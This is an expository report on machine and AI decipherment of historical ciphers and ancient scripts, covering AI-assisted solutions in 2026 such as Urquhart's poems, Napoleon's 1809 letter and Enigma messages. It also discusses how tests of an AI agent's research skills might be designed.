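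*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) raised the Ugaritic score to 65.9 per cent without the analysed Hebrew lexicon. A neural network learned to rewrite words from the lost language in the letters of the known one. A second procedure then matched words between the two vocabularies, keeping the total number of letter changes low and usually allowing each word only one match. The program alternated between the two steps, retraining the network from scratch each time so that bad matches in one round would have less effect on later rounds.

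The method depended heavily on knowledge of language change that the researchers had built into the program. For example, related words usually keep their sounds in the same order. When the researchers removed the part of the program that favoured matches in the same order, its Ugaritic score fell to zero. Removing the pairing procedure reduced the score to 8.6 per cent.

They also ran the first automatic experiment on Linear B. They gave the program 919 Linear B words and their 919 Greek equivalents in separate lists, and it paired 84.7 per cent correctly. For a harder version, modelled on Ventris's use of place names, they cut the Greek list to 455 names, including those of people and gods, so about half of the Linear B words had no partner. The program found 67.3 per cent of the correct pairs.

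However, both Greek lists came from a Linear B lexicon that scholars compiled after the decipherment. Every Greek name on the shorter list was therefore known to occur on the tablets, whereas Ventris had to guess which towns to look for. The program also didn't have to determine whether the language was Greek, a possibility that Ventris resisted until June 1952.

*Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a later program that does not need two of these advantages. It can work without word divisions, and it can compare several known languages to find the closest. It also uses the fact that sounds tend to change into similar sounds, such as b into p. The lost language must be written in an alphabet, so the program as it stands could not have read Linear B.

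| Lost language | Material supplied | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic (2010) | Separate words and an analysed Hebrew lexicon | 60.4% |
| Ugaritic (2019) | Separate words and a plain Hebrew word list | 65.9% |
| Ugaritic (2020) | Separate words and Hebrew stems | 77.8% |
| Linear B (2019) | 919 words and 919 Greek equivalents | 84.7% |
| Linear B (2019) | 919 words and 455 Greek names | 67.3% |
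| Gothic (2020) | Undivided text and Proto-Germanic stems | 82.0%, in the top ten |
| Gothic (2020) | Undivided text and Old Norse stems | 21.3%, in the top ten |
| Gothic (2020) | Undivided text and Old English stems | 4.6%, in the top ten |

For Gothic, an answer counted as correct if it was among the program's top ten suggestions. The program did far better when comparing Gothic with Proto-Germanic than with the other languages tested, but linguists reconstructed Proto-Germanic partly from Gothic. Someone who could not yet read Gothic would be more likely to have Old Norse or Old English for comparison.

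The program's measure of closeness identified the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, it found no clear relative, which agrees with the prevailing view among specialists. In a separate test on Iberian personal names, the right Latin equivalent was among the program's top ten suggestions 60 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent when it was given the sound values. The program had only 64 Latin name elements to choose from, and the test covered only names, so the results don't amount to a decipherment of Iberian.

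### Reading the page

All of these programs start from a transcription, but the documents in archives are handwritten. *Decipherment of Historical Manuscript Images* separated the symbols, then transcribed them, then deciphered them, and tested this approach on ten pages of the Copiale cipher and three of the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century manuscript in Latin. Two teams have since trained neural networks to produce German text directly from images of Copiale's lines.

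In *Learning to Decipher from Pixels* (*Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, 2026), Kang, De Gregorio and colleagues trained a network first on 66,492 lines of ordinary, unencrypted handwriting in several languages, then on 1,269 lines of Copiale with the German solution. On 370 lines kept for testing, the network got 11.03 per cent of characters and 33.03 per cent of words wrong. Without the training on ordinary handwriting, those figures rose to 46.10 and 98.48 per cent.

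In the same proceedings, Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues describe a network trained mainly on artificial lines. They set 115,000 lines from German works such as Goethe's *Faust* in a Copiale font and added stains and fading. They also had about 2,000 real lines. On the real manuscript, their direct method got 51.4 per cent of the output right, compared with 39.6 per cent for a pair of networks that transcribed the symbols and then decrypted them. The transcribing network alone had an accuracy of 91.1 per cent, so most of the pair's loss of accuracy came from the network that turned symbols into German. The solvers of 2011 had already published a key for that step, and an ordinary lookup table should have kept most of the accuracy.

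Both teams trained their networks on text that people had already deciphered. The networks can learn Copiale's key from examples, but they cannot break an unknown cipher.

Transcribing a new cipher and deciphering it depend on each other. George Lasry explains in his proceedings paper that the researcher has to discover the list of symbols, and that a failed decryption often reveals a mistake in the transcription. He therefore prefers a program that marks where each symbol is on the page, so that a person can check it. For the Borg cipher, he first transcribed five pages by hand, which took three and a half hours. After he trained a program on them, correcting its transcription of the next five pages took 45 minutes, and after more training another five took 20 minutes. The error rate fell from 11 to 5 per cent over the three rounds of training. With about 20,000 symbols to learn from, Lasry's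 programs reached error rates of 1.2 per cent on Copiale and 2.5 per cent on letters by Mary, Queen of Scots.

### The baseline for an AI agent

Language models can now use these older tools. Matthew Green's toolkit Decipher gives them classical solvers. At the 2026 conference, Kopal, Kray and Esslinger presented CrypLLM, a chat assistant built into the codebreaking program CrypTool 2.

If a test states the cipher type and the language, the baseline is a conventional solver, and a tester should run one on the same transcription before giving the task to an agent. If the solver succeeds in seconds and the agent takes six hours, the agent has shown that it can eventually find or write such a program. That ability is useful but has little to do with keeping track of a long investigation. Forbidding solvers would not help much, since an agent that can write code can rebuild hill climbing from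 the five steps above.

A harder test could leave more of the preparation to the agent by starting from page images and not stating the cipher type. Programs can help identify the type, and Knight's list includes a 2014 paper on doing so, but a detector can only identify types its designers included. If the type is wrong, further searching is useless, as with the Zodiac Killer's second cipher. According to Vals AI, people who worked on the numbers in Urquhart's book tried frequency analysis and substitution and seem to have missed a crucial hint, though the solution based on that hint is disputed.

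The Gothic results show that the choice of sources matters just as much. An agent working in an archive would have to decide for itself which letters, word lists or codebooks to look for, and might learn only much later that it had chosen badly.

The AI would also have to judge the solver's result. A solver always returns its best key, even when the text is in a different language or the cipher is of a different type than the solver assumes. The score can rank the keys the solver tried, but it can't show that the right key was among them.

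## What have AI models done with historical ciphers nobody had solved?

Between late August and October 2026, people using AI models solved a series of historical ciphers that specialists had listed as unsolved. In several cases the model did most of what the older programs left to people. It picked the target or transcribed the page, guessed how the cipher worked and wrote its own search program.

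### Urquhart's two poems

Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, ended his book *Logopandecteision* (1653) with a puzzle called the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each. The magazine *Notes and Queries* published it as an open problem in 1899, and Klaus Schmeh later put it on his list of the top 50 unsolved encrypted messages. Jaff reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved it in 44 minutes, using 176,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

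Earlier solvers had tried to work out which letter each number stood for. The model noticed instead that the numbers directly follow 32 petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations, and that he emphasizes the number 32. A poem beside the cipher also promises readers "his own heart's wishes", and the petitions often end with words like "wish" or "desire". The first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second petition, and so on. The solution takes the first letter of each of these words.

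| Petition | Number in line 1 | Letter | Number in line 2 | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | O | 25 | M |
| 2 | 3 | G | 15 | A |
| 3 | 27 | O | 13 | K |
| 4 | 38 | D | 6 | E |
| 5 | 32 | U | 11 | H |
| 6 | 14 | P | 20 | I |
| 7 | 21 | H | 5 | M |

The fifth word of the first petition begins with O, for example, and its twenty-fifth begins with M. The first line reads O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND, and the second line asks God to MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF THIS LAND. Counting how often each number appears could not have solved the cipher, because the same number stands for different letters in different petitions. In the first line, 3 stands for G, R, E, O and A.

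The solution leaves the solver very little freedom. One position works only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" counts as a single word. Specifying which of the 64 positions is the exception takes six bits, whereas 64 letters of English contain about 200 bits of redundancy.

The model then solved a longer puzzle of the same kind, the Cyphral Octastich in Urquhart's *The Jewel* (1652). It has 285 numbers, and this time each one counts words on a page of the book. They decode to an eight-line prayer for Charles II, followed by a short ending that Urquhart called the Decagram. The Decagram reads AMEN, SO BE IT, which has ten letters, as its name suggests.

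Urquhart seems to have saved effort by taking the first word on each page that began with the letter he needed. In an electronic text of the book, 231 of 275 readable positions fit this habit exactly, and the other 44 are off by one to three words, which the model attributed to things like hyphenated words. A wrong rule should not produce this pattern, so the pattern is evidence for the solution even apart from the readable English.

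The decipherment has two flaws. The first is that from the 159th number onwards, each letter comes from the page before the expected one. The book's length partly explains this, since it has only 284 numbered pages and one number was bound to be left over. The second is in the fifth line, where nine letters come out as CONERTHTO. The model tried shifting the page, dropping a letter and assuming misprints, but none of these gave English, so it left the nine letters blank. Eight of the nine still fit Urquhart's habit of taking the first suitable word, so the fault is probably in his text or the printer's numbers rather than in the rule.

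### Which copies contain the ciphers?

Jaff's model worked from an 1834 reprint of *Logopandecteision*. The British Library's copy of the 1653 edition apparently lacks the Distich, and some commenters on Schneier on Security (2026) wondered whether a later printer had added it. Another commenter, kjfriedo, replied that the National Library of Scotland has a 1653 copy that includes the Distich. The same commenter also reported that the University of Glasgow had supplied scans of its 1652 copy of *The Jewel* and confirmed that the leaves with the Octastich belong to the volume.

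The scans also made it possible to check the most doubtful part of the solution. Positions 149 to 157 gave CONERTHTO again. Position 158 gave T by the normal rule, and the next three gave H, I and S with the one-page shift, although the H depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines. The page numbers are continuous, so a missing page does not explain the shift. Kjfriedo had not yet checked all 285 positions.

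David Oranchak, who helped solve the Zodiac Killer's second cipher, wrote in the same thread on 7 November that both of Claude's solutions appear to be correct. He had made a video showing how to verify them. He had traced the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to one from 1983, and he asked for help finding the originals. Kjfriedo's shelfmarks, which anyone can look up, may help him find them. The originals matter for establishing who wrote the ciphers and when, but not for whether the rule is correct. Two people have now applied the rule without relying on Jaff's word, and both checks support it.

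### The letter to Marmont

In March 1809, as Austria prepared for war, Napoleon had his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy, send a coded letter to General Auguste de Marmont in Dalmatia, far from the main French army. IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026) describes the letter as one line of ordinary French followed by 24 lines of numbers, letters and invented signs. The coded lines contain about 1,300 units drawn from 155 different symbols, some for letters and some for whole words. Researchers had already identified 33 of the symbols, but the codebook was lost.

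Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, according to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*. The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal. Transcribing such a page and breaking its code are normally jobs for different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

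The model divided the scan into regions and identified the symbols. It then searched for a key by simulated annealing, a form of hill climbing. It scored the results by comparing them with French texts by Alexandre Dumas, Victor Hugo and Marmont himself. Six hours after the prompt, it had a readable account of French and allied forces in Bavaria, Poland, Saxony and Italy, and of Russian troops moving towards Austria.

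Church told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He spent some evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo to verify it. Church argued to Live Science that there is "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent text that fits the history.

A rough calculation supports him for most of the key. If each of the 155 symbols could stand for any of 8,000 words, and French is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance is roughly 630 letters. The letter itself is at least twice that long. But as with any code, there is little evidence to confirm the meaning of a whole-word symbol that appears only once or twice.

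Using Marmont's writings raises another doubt, because they could have suggested what the letter should contain. Church therefore reran the analysis without the texts connected with Napoleon and Marmont, but the model may still have been trained on them. Knowing the history could help a model guess a rare word, though it could hardly make a wrong key work across 1,300 units.

### Two wars' radio messages

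GPT-6 Astra also broke a German army Enigma message of 82 letters, known as MVUEH, which had resisted attempts since 2005. According to *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026), Carter Leffer asked the model only to see whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on Weierud's website, Crypto Cellar Research. The model picked MVUEH as the most promising. It suspected that the text resembled another message from 10 July 1941, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017.

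After trying many other approaches, the model used the repeated place name ROSENOW ROSENOW as a crib. It wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the wartime machine that searched for settings consistent with a crib. The decrypted message was a request for a route of march and an immediate reply by radio. The two messages were nearly identical, but their keys were completely different, so the key from 2017 did not help. Transcription errors and a rare movement of the left-hand rotor probably made the message harder to break.

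Weierud confirmed the solution, and the message's header provides a separate check. *MVUEH* (2026), an online case study of the break, explains that the sender transmitted one rotor position, GTA, openly and used it to encipher the message's starting position as KCI. The recovered key deciphers KCI to RWD, and the message is readable when deciphered from RWD. A wrong key would pass this check about once in 17,576 attempts.

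Soon afterwards, on 20 September, someone used Claude Opus 5 to break a second Enigma message, according to a comment by Weierud under *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026). The message had 63 letters and was from the same month as the first. The crib was a common signature, HARTJENSTEIN, with an X at each end.

A message from the First World War needed less detective work. It was one of a set of German radio messages in the ADFGVX cipher, which replaces each character with a pair of letters chosen from those six and then rearranges the resulting letters. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) mentions that a list of known keys for the cipher already existed. GPT-6 Astra decoded the message with a historical keyword and matched its contents to naval records from 1918, according to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026).

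### Tomokiyo's list

Tomokiyo keeps a list called "Unsolved Historical Ciphers" on his website. In the AFP story that The Straits Times carried in October, he said that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on it since mid-September. He called 2026 a turning point. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo said he had mixed feelings himself because the difficult problems seemed to have been solved so easily.

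The change was quick. In February, Tomokiyo had tried an AI on a puzzle from a Japanese television series, and it failed. The puzzle was a 36-digit number whose prime factors occur 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 times, which spells ENIGMA if 1 is A, 2 is B and so on. Cryptiana records the failure but not which AI Tomokiyo used, so part of the difference may come from the choice of model.

Tomokiyo's "most" is the best available measure of the recent AI solutions as a whole, because he compiled the list before the new models came out and did not choose its entries to suit them. It is still imprecise, since the AFP story gives no total and does not name the ciphers that remain unsolved. Cryptiana noted in April that the list included three ciphers from the correspondence of Emperor Charles V. It also included a French minister's letter of 1657, which Tomokiyo thought might be too short to solve by analysis.

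He expects some of the remaining problems to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. If he is right, these ciphers differ from the ones already solved, and a tester can't estimate an agent's chances on them from the success rate on the others.

### Undeciphered scripts

As of early December 2026, no accepted AI decipherment of an unread ancient script was known. Linear A, the Cretan script from which Linear B developed, remains undeciphered. Scholars can guess the sounds of many of its signs from Linear B, but they do not know the language it records.

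AI has done much better with damaged texts in languages that people can already read. Long Now reports that Ithaca, a model trained on tens of thousands of ancient Greek inscriptions, filled gaps in Athenian decrees with 62 per cent accuracy. Experts working alone managed 25 per cent, and experts using Ithaca reached 72 per cent.

When the language is unknown, a solver has no readable text to score a key against. GPT-6 Astra could compare each attempt at Marmont's letter with the French of Dumas and Hugo, but nobody has a readable book in the language of Linear A. A correct set of sound values and a wrong one could therefore both produce syllables that mean nothing to the solver.

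When little text survives, even preparing for a decipherment is difficult. About 200 inscriptions survive in Cypro-Minoan, a script used in Cyprus some 3,500 years ago, and scholars disagreed about whether its many signs belonged to three separate forms. Miguel Valério and Michele Corazza built a neural network that grouped signs by their shape and by the signs around them, to find which were variants of one another. Valério concluded that there are about 60 signs, each for a syllable. To check the method, the researchers compared its results with a related script that scholars can read, and found it right 70 per cent of the time. The work helps establish a list of signs but doesn't identify the sound of any of them.

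Rongorongo, from Easter Island, shows that scarce text and an unknown language are not the only obstacles to decipherment. The 26 surviving tablets have perhaps 12,000 characters, far more than Marmont's letter, and the language is related to one that islanders still speak. The computational linguist Richard Sproat calls it "kind of a decipherer's dream", yet nobody has come close to a convincing decipherment. The formula for unicity distance assumes that the solver knows what kind of system the signs belong to, which still has to be worked out for Rongorongo.

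Valério doubts that a neural network could crack Cypro-Minoan alone, and Yannis Assael, who helped create Ithaca, thinks such networks need more data than these scripts provide. Both gave their views before the results of autumn 2026 and were talking about networks trained for a single purpose. An agent that can read the scholarship and write its own programs may get further with the same evidence, but it would still have to persuade specialists with little text to test its answer on.

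### What a tester can learn from the successes

The solutions show that current models can solve previously unsolved ciphers, sometimes with no help during the run, but they don't establish a success rate. Jaff had spent months trying to get models to solve an important cipher, and no other leading model produced a verified solution, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts. Fable's closing report mentions a file on the status of famous ciphers. A tester would learn more from a file like that, if it included every abandoned attempt, than from the solved poem.

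For the Enigma messages, the total is closer to being known. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) reports that twelve texts were still unbroken after the MVUEH solution. A model may never have seriously tried most of them, so they shouldn't be counted as twelve failures.

Models and their users also tended to choose problems that looked solvable. Jaff told Fable to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers, and steered it away from the hardest ones, such as the last part of Kryptos. Jaff thinks other models could have solved the Distich too, and that Fable's strength was noticing how tractable it was. Choosing a good problem is a research skill, but if two agents choose different ciphers, their results can't show which is the better investigator.

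Breen suggests looking for problems that experts have already identified, with digitised sources and solutions that code can help to find. Tomokiyo's list and Weierud's website provide such problems, and people spent years assembling them. The MVUEH crib came from a message that a person had broken in 2017. It is fair to credit the model with the work done during the run, but people had already done some of the investigation.

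A study can avoid selective reporting by starting from a fixed set of texts. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, does this with enciphered postcards and examines transcription and decipherment separately.

The main limit of these solutions as a test of long investigation is how little time they took. Church says AI mostly brings persistence, and Jaff also credits Fable with it, but the Distich took 44 minutes, Marmont's letter six hours and MVUEH two days. The Distich run used 176,000 tokens, or roughly 130,000 words, which fits in the context window of many current models, so it tested memory very little. Six hours of simulated annealing can also consist largely of waiting for a program to finish. Rejewski spent longer than any of these runs on a calculation that kept failing before he questioned his assumption about the entry drum.

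MVUEH is the most promising case to study, because the model tried many approaches before it found one that worked. Its logs could show whether it kept track of what it had ruled out or just tried things until one succeeded. Weierud was still analysing the logs in September and had only some of them. He could not tell, for example, where the model had found two archive files it cited.

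## Which skills does a decipherment test isolate?

Decipherment requires at least six skills, and failure alone doesn't show which one an agent lacked. The agent may have confused two symbols early on or forgotten a finding near the end. For each skill, a tester could supply help that makes it largely unnecessary.

| Skill | A case that turned on it | Help that replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the signs | Before Bennett's list, scholars counted two versions of one Linear B sign as different signs | A correct transcription |
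| Finding the rule | The Zodiac Killer's second cipher ran diagonally, and most solvers assumed plain substitution | The type of cipher and the reading order |
| Searching for the key | A program could not solve that cipher's first nine rows until Oranchak fixed three phrases | Part of the key, or a working solver |
| Using outside knowledge | Ventris looked for Amnisos because Homer mentions it | The language, word lists and related documents |
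| Checking | AFIO announced a solution to Armstrong's letter without trying it on new text | A verdict on each proposed key |
| Integrating results over time | Ventris moved one sign on his grid and could then explain an ending that had puzzled him months earlier | An accurate record of what the agent has established |

Two agents can get the same score for different reasons, and a tester can tell them apart by supplying one skill at a time. Suppose that an agent needs all six skills to solve a cipher, and that each succeeds or fails independently. An agent that is perfect at five skills and succeeds at the sixth half the time will solve 50 per cent of its ciphers. So will an agent that succeeds at each skill about 89 per cent of the time. If the tester supplies the first agent's weak skill perfectly, its score rises to 100 per cent. The second agent's score rises only to about 56 per cent,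 whichever skill the tester supplies.

Help that makes no difference can also mislead a tester. An agent that can neither find the rule nor apply it will still fail when told the rule. A tester who tried only that hint might wrongly conclude that the agent had no trouble finding the rule.

### Telling the agent the rule

Visual Cipher Bench contains the best example of such an experiment so far, although its puzzles are new and short. Hong and colleagues divided their 40 puzzles into four groups of ten. Five of the eight models they tested scored below 1 per cent overall.

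GPT-6 Astra's leading score of 26.7 per cent came mostly from spatial puzzles, where it succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts. In these puzzles, the drawings usually show what to do, such as folding a shape, and the agent has to do it correctly. Astra solved 13.3 per cent of the logic puzzles, 13.3 per cent of those that needed outside knowledge such as Morse code, and none of those that required it to work out a new rule from examples. This suggests that finding rules is the hard part, but the solutions to the rule puzzles might also have been harder to carry out.

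To find out, Hong and colleagues compared the effects of their rule hints and control hints on ten puzzles. In a puzzle called Firm Friends, for example, the control hint explained that the pictured objects form six pairs, and that each pair gives two words to fit into a grid. The rule hint explained that the two names in a pair swap their opening consonant sounds. Neither hint gave away the answer. The agents also tried each puzzle with both hints together. The numbers of successes were:

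| Group | Attempts per condition | No hint | Control hint | Rule hint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (2 puzzles) | 18 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Logic (3) | 27 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Rule induction (3) | 27 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Outside knowledge (2) | 18 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All ten | 90 | 11 (12.2%) | 15 (16.7%) | 46 (51.1%) | 52 (57.8%) |

On the rule-induction puzzles, success rose from 0 to 85.2 per cent. The control makes it unlikely that the agents improved just because they had more text to read or had been told how to set up the puzzle. The control is imperfect, because some of the rule hints are nearly twice as long as their counterparts.

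Ten puzzles are too few to establish how well this generalizes. The rule hint produced 35 extra successes, and 23 of them came from three puzzles. On the other seven, success rose only from 17 to 37 per cent. Repeated attempts at one puzzle also share whatever makes that puzzle easy or hard, so 27 attempts at three puzzles provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 27 puzzles would.

The hints for those three puzzles are also almost programs. One gives which letters move in each round, how far they move and when to stop, so an agent only has to write and run the code. Knowing the rule of a historical cipher leaves more to do. For example, someone who knew that the Zodiac cipher ran diagonally would still have had to find the values of 63 symbols.

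Even with the rule, the agents solved the logic puzzles in only 6 of 27 attempts, and they often tried every combination. This weakness in searching became visible only once the agents had the rule.

The experiment does not separate finding a rule from checking it. The hint would help an agent that had thought of the right rule but chosen another without testing just as much as one that had never thought of the right rule. Most of the wrong answers that Hong and colleagues audited came from agents that had found a rule that fit some of the examples and never tried it on the rest. Successful agents wrote down several candidate rules and tested them on every example.

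In one puzzle, a numbered seal could stand for either SHOE or POST, because both combine with "horn" and "box". Only a closed loop of fifteen compound words, including HORSESHOE and SHOESTRING, shows which is right. An agent has to keep both words as candidates until it finds that loop, just as it would with ALL IS WELL and ILL AS WELL, which have the same pattern of repeated letters.

### Is finding the rule always the hard part?

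Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, ran a similar experiment with a better-matched control. Their agents had to draw a path across a grid and work out from rejected attempts which hidden rules the path had to obey. A score near 100 means that an agent needed about as few actions as the people who had played the games. On eight games, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help, 63.6 with general advice as long as the statement of the rules, and 97.8 with the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 8.0, 9.1 and 10.1 under the same conditions. Qwen played badly even when given the rules, so its low score without them is weak evidence about whether it could find them.

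In a separate set of 17 games, they also replaced a labelled text version of the board with its raw grid of 64 by 64 values. Opus 5's score hardly changed, from 30.6 to 30.3, but Kimi K3's fell from 24.6 to 8.7. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 with the labelled board but lower with the raw one. The ranking of agents in a decipherment test could likewise depend on whether they are given page images or transcriptions.

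Other experiments have found that agents can know a rule and still fail to follow it. *ICLWorld* (2026) gave agents computer and robot tasks with a user's rule, and asked them to identify the rule before they acted. In 53 to 69 per cent of cases, they identified it correctly but did not follow it. *RuleTrek* (2026) scored eleven models separately on finding the relevant rules in long documents and on applying a verified set. The best scores were 62.5 per cent for finding the rules and 60.4 per cent for applying them.

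In *ExplorationBench* (2026), agents explored an invented programming language whose manual was wrong in places. Even on tasks where an agent had correctly stated every rule it needed, it succeeded only 73.4 per cent of the time.

These tasks differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly, but the results show that rule-finding is not always the main obstacle and that this varies by model and task. A hint experiment on historical ciphers is still needed to test whether it is the main obstacle there.

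Few of these experiments helped agents integrate their findings. One exception is *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested agents in the video game Minecraft. Hints that guided discovery without revealing the solution roughly doubled success rates. Adding a second agent to act as a scientist and consolidate the findings raised them by another 7.5 to 14 percentage points. This agent also helped with the experiments, so the gain can't be credited to better record-keeping alone.

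### Encrypted postcards

Enciphered postcards, mostly from the early twentieth century, are much closer to a real archive. Antal, Pavuk and Zajac drew on a collection of 988 of them in *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*. Most use simple substitution, so a standard solver could find the key once someone had typed in the text. The researchers asked two OpenAI models to transcribe selected cards and then decipher them.

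| Card | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for letters | Many misread numbers, a few words deciphered | Nearly correct transcription, deciphered with small mistakes |
| Pigpen symbols | Could not transcribe them | Nearly correct after corrections, deciphered only with outside help |
| Letters, numbers and symbols mixed | Could not transcribe them | Partly correct, five words deciphered |

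Pigpen is a cipher that replaces each letter with the outline of its compartment in a grid, sometimes with a dot. GPT-5.2 had trouble noticing that the Pigpen card was upside down. After the researchers corrected the transcription, it still could not find the key, even when they told it to try every possibility. It read the message when they gave it a picture of the key. In another attempt, they told it to search online for the key. They rejected the first one it found and told it to try another, which was correct. Because the researchers had already corrected the transcription, they could see that the model's weakness on this card was in searching for the key.

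The comparison between the models doesn't separate decipherment from transcription as cleanly. The researchers either tested decipherment only after a model had produced a usable transcription, or had the model work from its own faulty one. GPT-4o correctly guessed both the cipher and the key of the number card, but most of its deciphered text was wrong because it had misread numbers. The study concludes that only GPT-5.2 is suitable for breaking this type of cipher, but showing that would have required giving both models the same correct transcription.

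Reading and deciphering also make each other easier. GPT-5.2 corrected most of its misread numbers as the words became clear, much as Lasry uses failed decryptions to find errors in a transcription. A test that scored only the first transcription would not count those corrections.

The study gives worked examples, usually one card for each kind of cipher, but no success rates. Both models are also well behind those that solved the Marmont letter and the Enigma messages in autumn 2026.

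Another paper in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, by Reinares and colleagues, shows how a program can appear to compare signs when it is mostly matching handwriting with handwriting. Their program grouped the symbols of six sets of documents by appearance and matched them with known alphabets. It assigned most of the documents to the Copiale alphabet, including the Zodiac Killer's ciphers, with a score of 76 per cent. Copiale was the only alphabet in the collection that came from handwriting, while the rest came from printed fonts.

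### Attacks on modern algorithms

*CryptanalysisBench* has 191 tasks, mostly based on algorithms that cryptographers submitted to American standards competitions. The first tier has 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. The second has 142 for which the researchers, with a few exceptions, found no published practical attack. Agents try these at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. A third tier, the challenge set, contains partly weakened versions of well-known ciphers such as AES, which protects much internet traffic. This tier is a target for the future, since the best published attack on the AES version in it would take about 2⁹⁹ steps, far too many for any computer to run.

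The table shows the percentage of tasks on which a model produced a working attack in at least one of two runs of two hours each.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
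| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Between them, the models broke 14 second-tier algorithms at full strength, but only two of those breaks exploited a flaw in the design. Most of the others exploited bugs in the designers' own code. One of the two design flaws was new. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries were enough to recover the whole secret key of an algorithm called SpoC.

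This work demands different skills from historical decipherment. The agent has the algorithm's source code, so it does not have to read handwriting or guess how the cipher works. It can choose messages for the system to encrypt and study the results, which nobody can do with Perwich's letter. The secret is usually a string of random bits, so knowing French spelling or Restoration politics does not help. The agent can also run its attack to see whether it works. It most needs mathematics and the ability to write a fast, correct program.

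When the agents failed, they had usually found the right weakness but had not turned it into a working attack in time. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 first-tier algorithms, up from 42. It also succeeded on 57 second-tier tasks that it had previously failed, and in about 49 of them it had already found the weakness during the shorter run. Mythos 5 often timed out on tasks it could solve with more time, whereas most of the timeouts in Visual Cipher Bench came from agents that had not narrowed down the possibilities.

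The researchers also gave three models a document describing a known attack on each first-tier algorithm, which resembles a rule hint. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 to 45 successes, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. But in nearly half of the successes, the agent never opened the document, so it can't explain those results. On one algorithm the document hurt Sonnet 5, which followed the long published attack and did not finish, although it had earlier found a much shorter one on its own. A tester who supplies help should therefore check the log to see whether the agent used it.

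### What decipherment leaves out

Decipherment gives an agent little chance to show skill at choosing experiments, which is the main decision in much scientific work. A decipherer can run any number of calculations but can't ask a dead writer to encrypt another message. The closest equivalent is deciding which archive to search for another letter in the same cipher. ExplorationBench suggests that choosing experiments matters. It gave each system the experiments from that system's own best run, without letting it choose any, and nine of the ten systems then did worse in the invented programming language. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets the best of three runs in which the system chose its own experiments against a single replay.

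The evidence in a finished archive also stays the same. Wartime codebreakers faced an opponent who could change the machine or the procedure, so a correct finding could later become wrong. An agent working on an old letter can revise its beliefs, but it never has to notice that the facts have changed.

Decipherment is attractive as a test because it often has one right answer, which makes it easy to mark. It therefore doesn't test the judgement needed for questions without a single right answer. Finding the key to the letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, made them readable, but two good historians could still disagree about how honest she was with the French ambassador. A tester could also ask an agent to interpret the text it has deciphered, but the interpretation would be harder to mark.

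Real investigations also depend on other people. Ventris circulated questionnaires and Work Notes, and Church asked Tomokiyo to check his reading of the Marmont letter. Somebody had to persuade a library to scan its copy of *The Jewel*. An agent in a sealed test never has to decide whom to trust, ask someone for a document or persuade a sceptic.

### Do the skills transfer?

A decipherment test would be more useful if its results also indicated how well an AI would do other research. The argument that they do is that the work is similar. A historian tracing a forged document, or an engineer looking for the cause of an old failure, also has to form hypotheses from incomplete evidence, test them against the rest of the evidence and remember which conclusions were guesses. Bennett moved from Japanese coded messages to Linear B and did well at both. But such careers are weak evidence, because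 there is no list of codebreakers who changed fields and did badly.

However, a high score may come from abilities that matter much less elsewhere, such as familiarity with letter patterns or with the standard ways of attacking a cipher. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) examined 50 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to work out the laws of invented physical worlds. In eight failures each, the models had the right idea but wrote the wrong code. Otherwise, Opus seemed weaker at reasoning and at monitoring its own work, while GPT-5.5 seemed more attached to familiar kinds of law. An agent with that attachment might do well on ordinary historical ciphers and badly on a new problem in physics.

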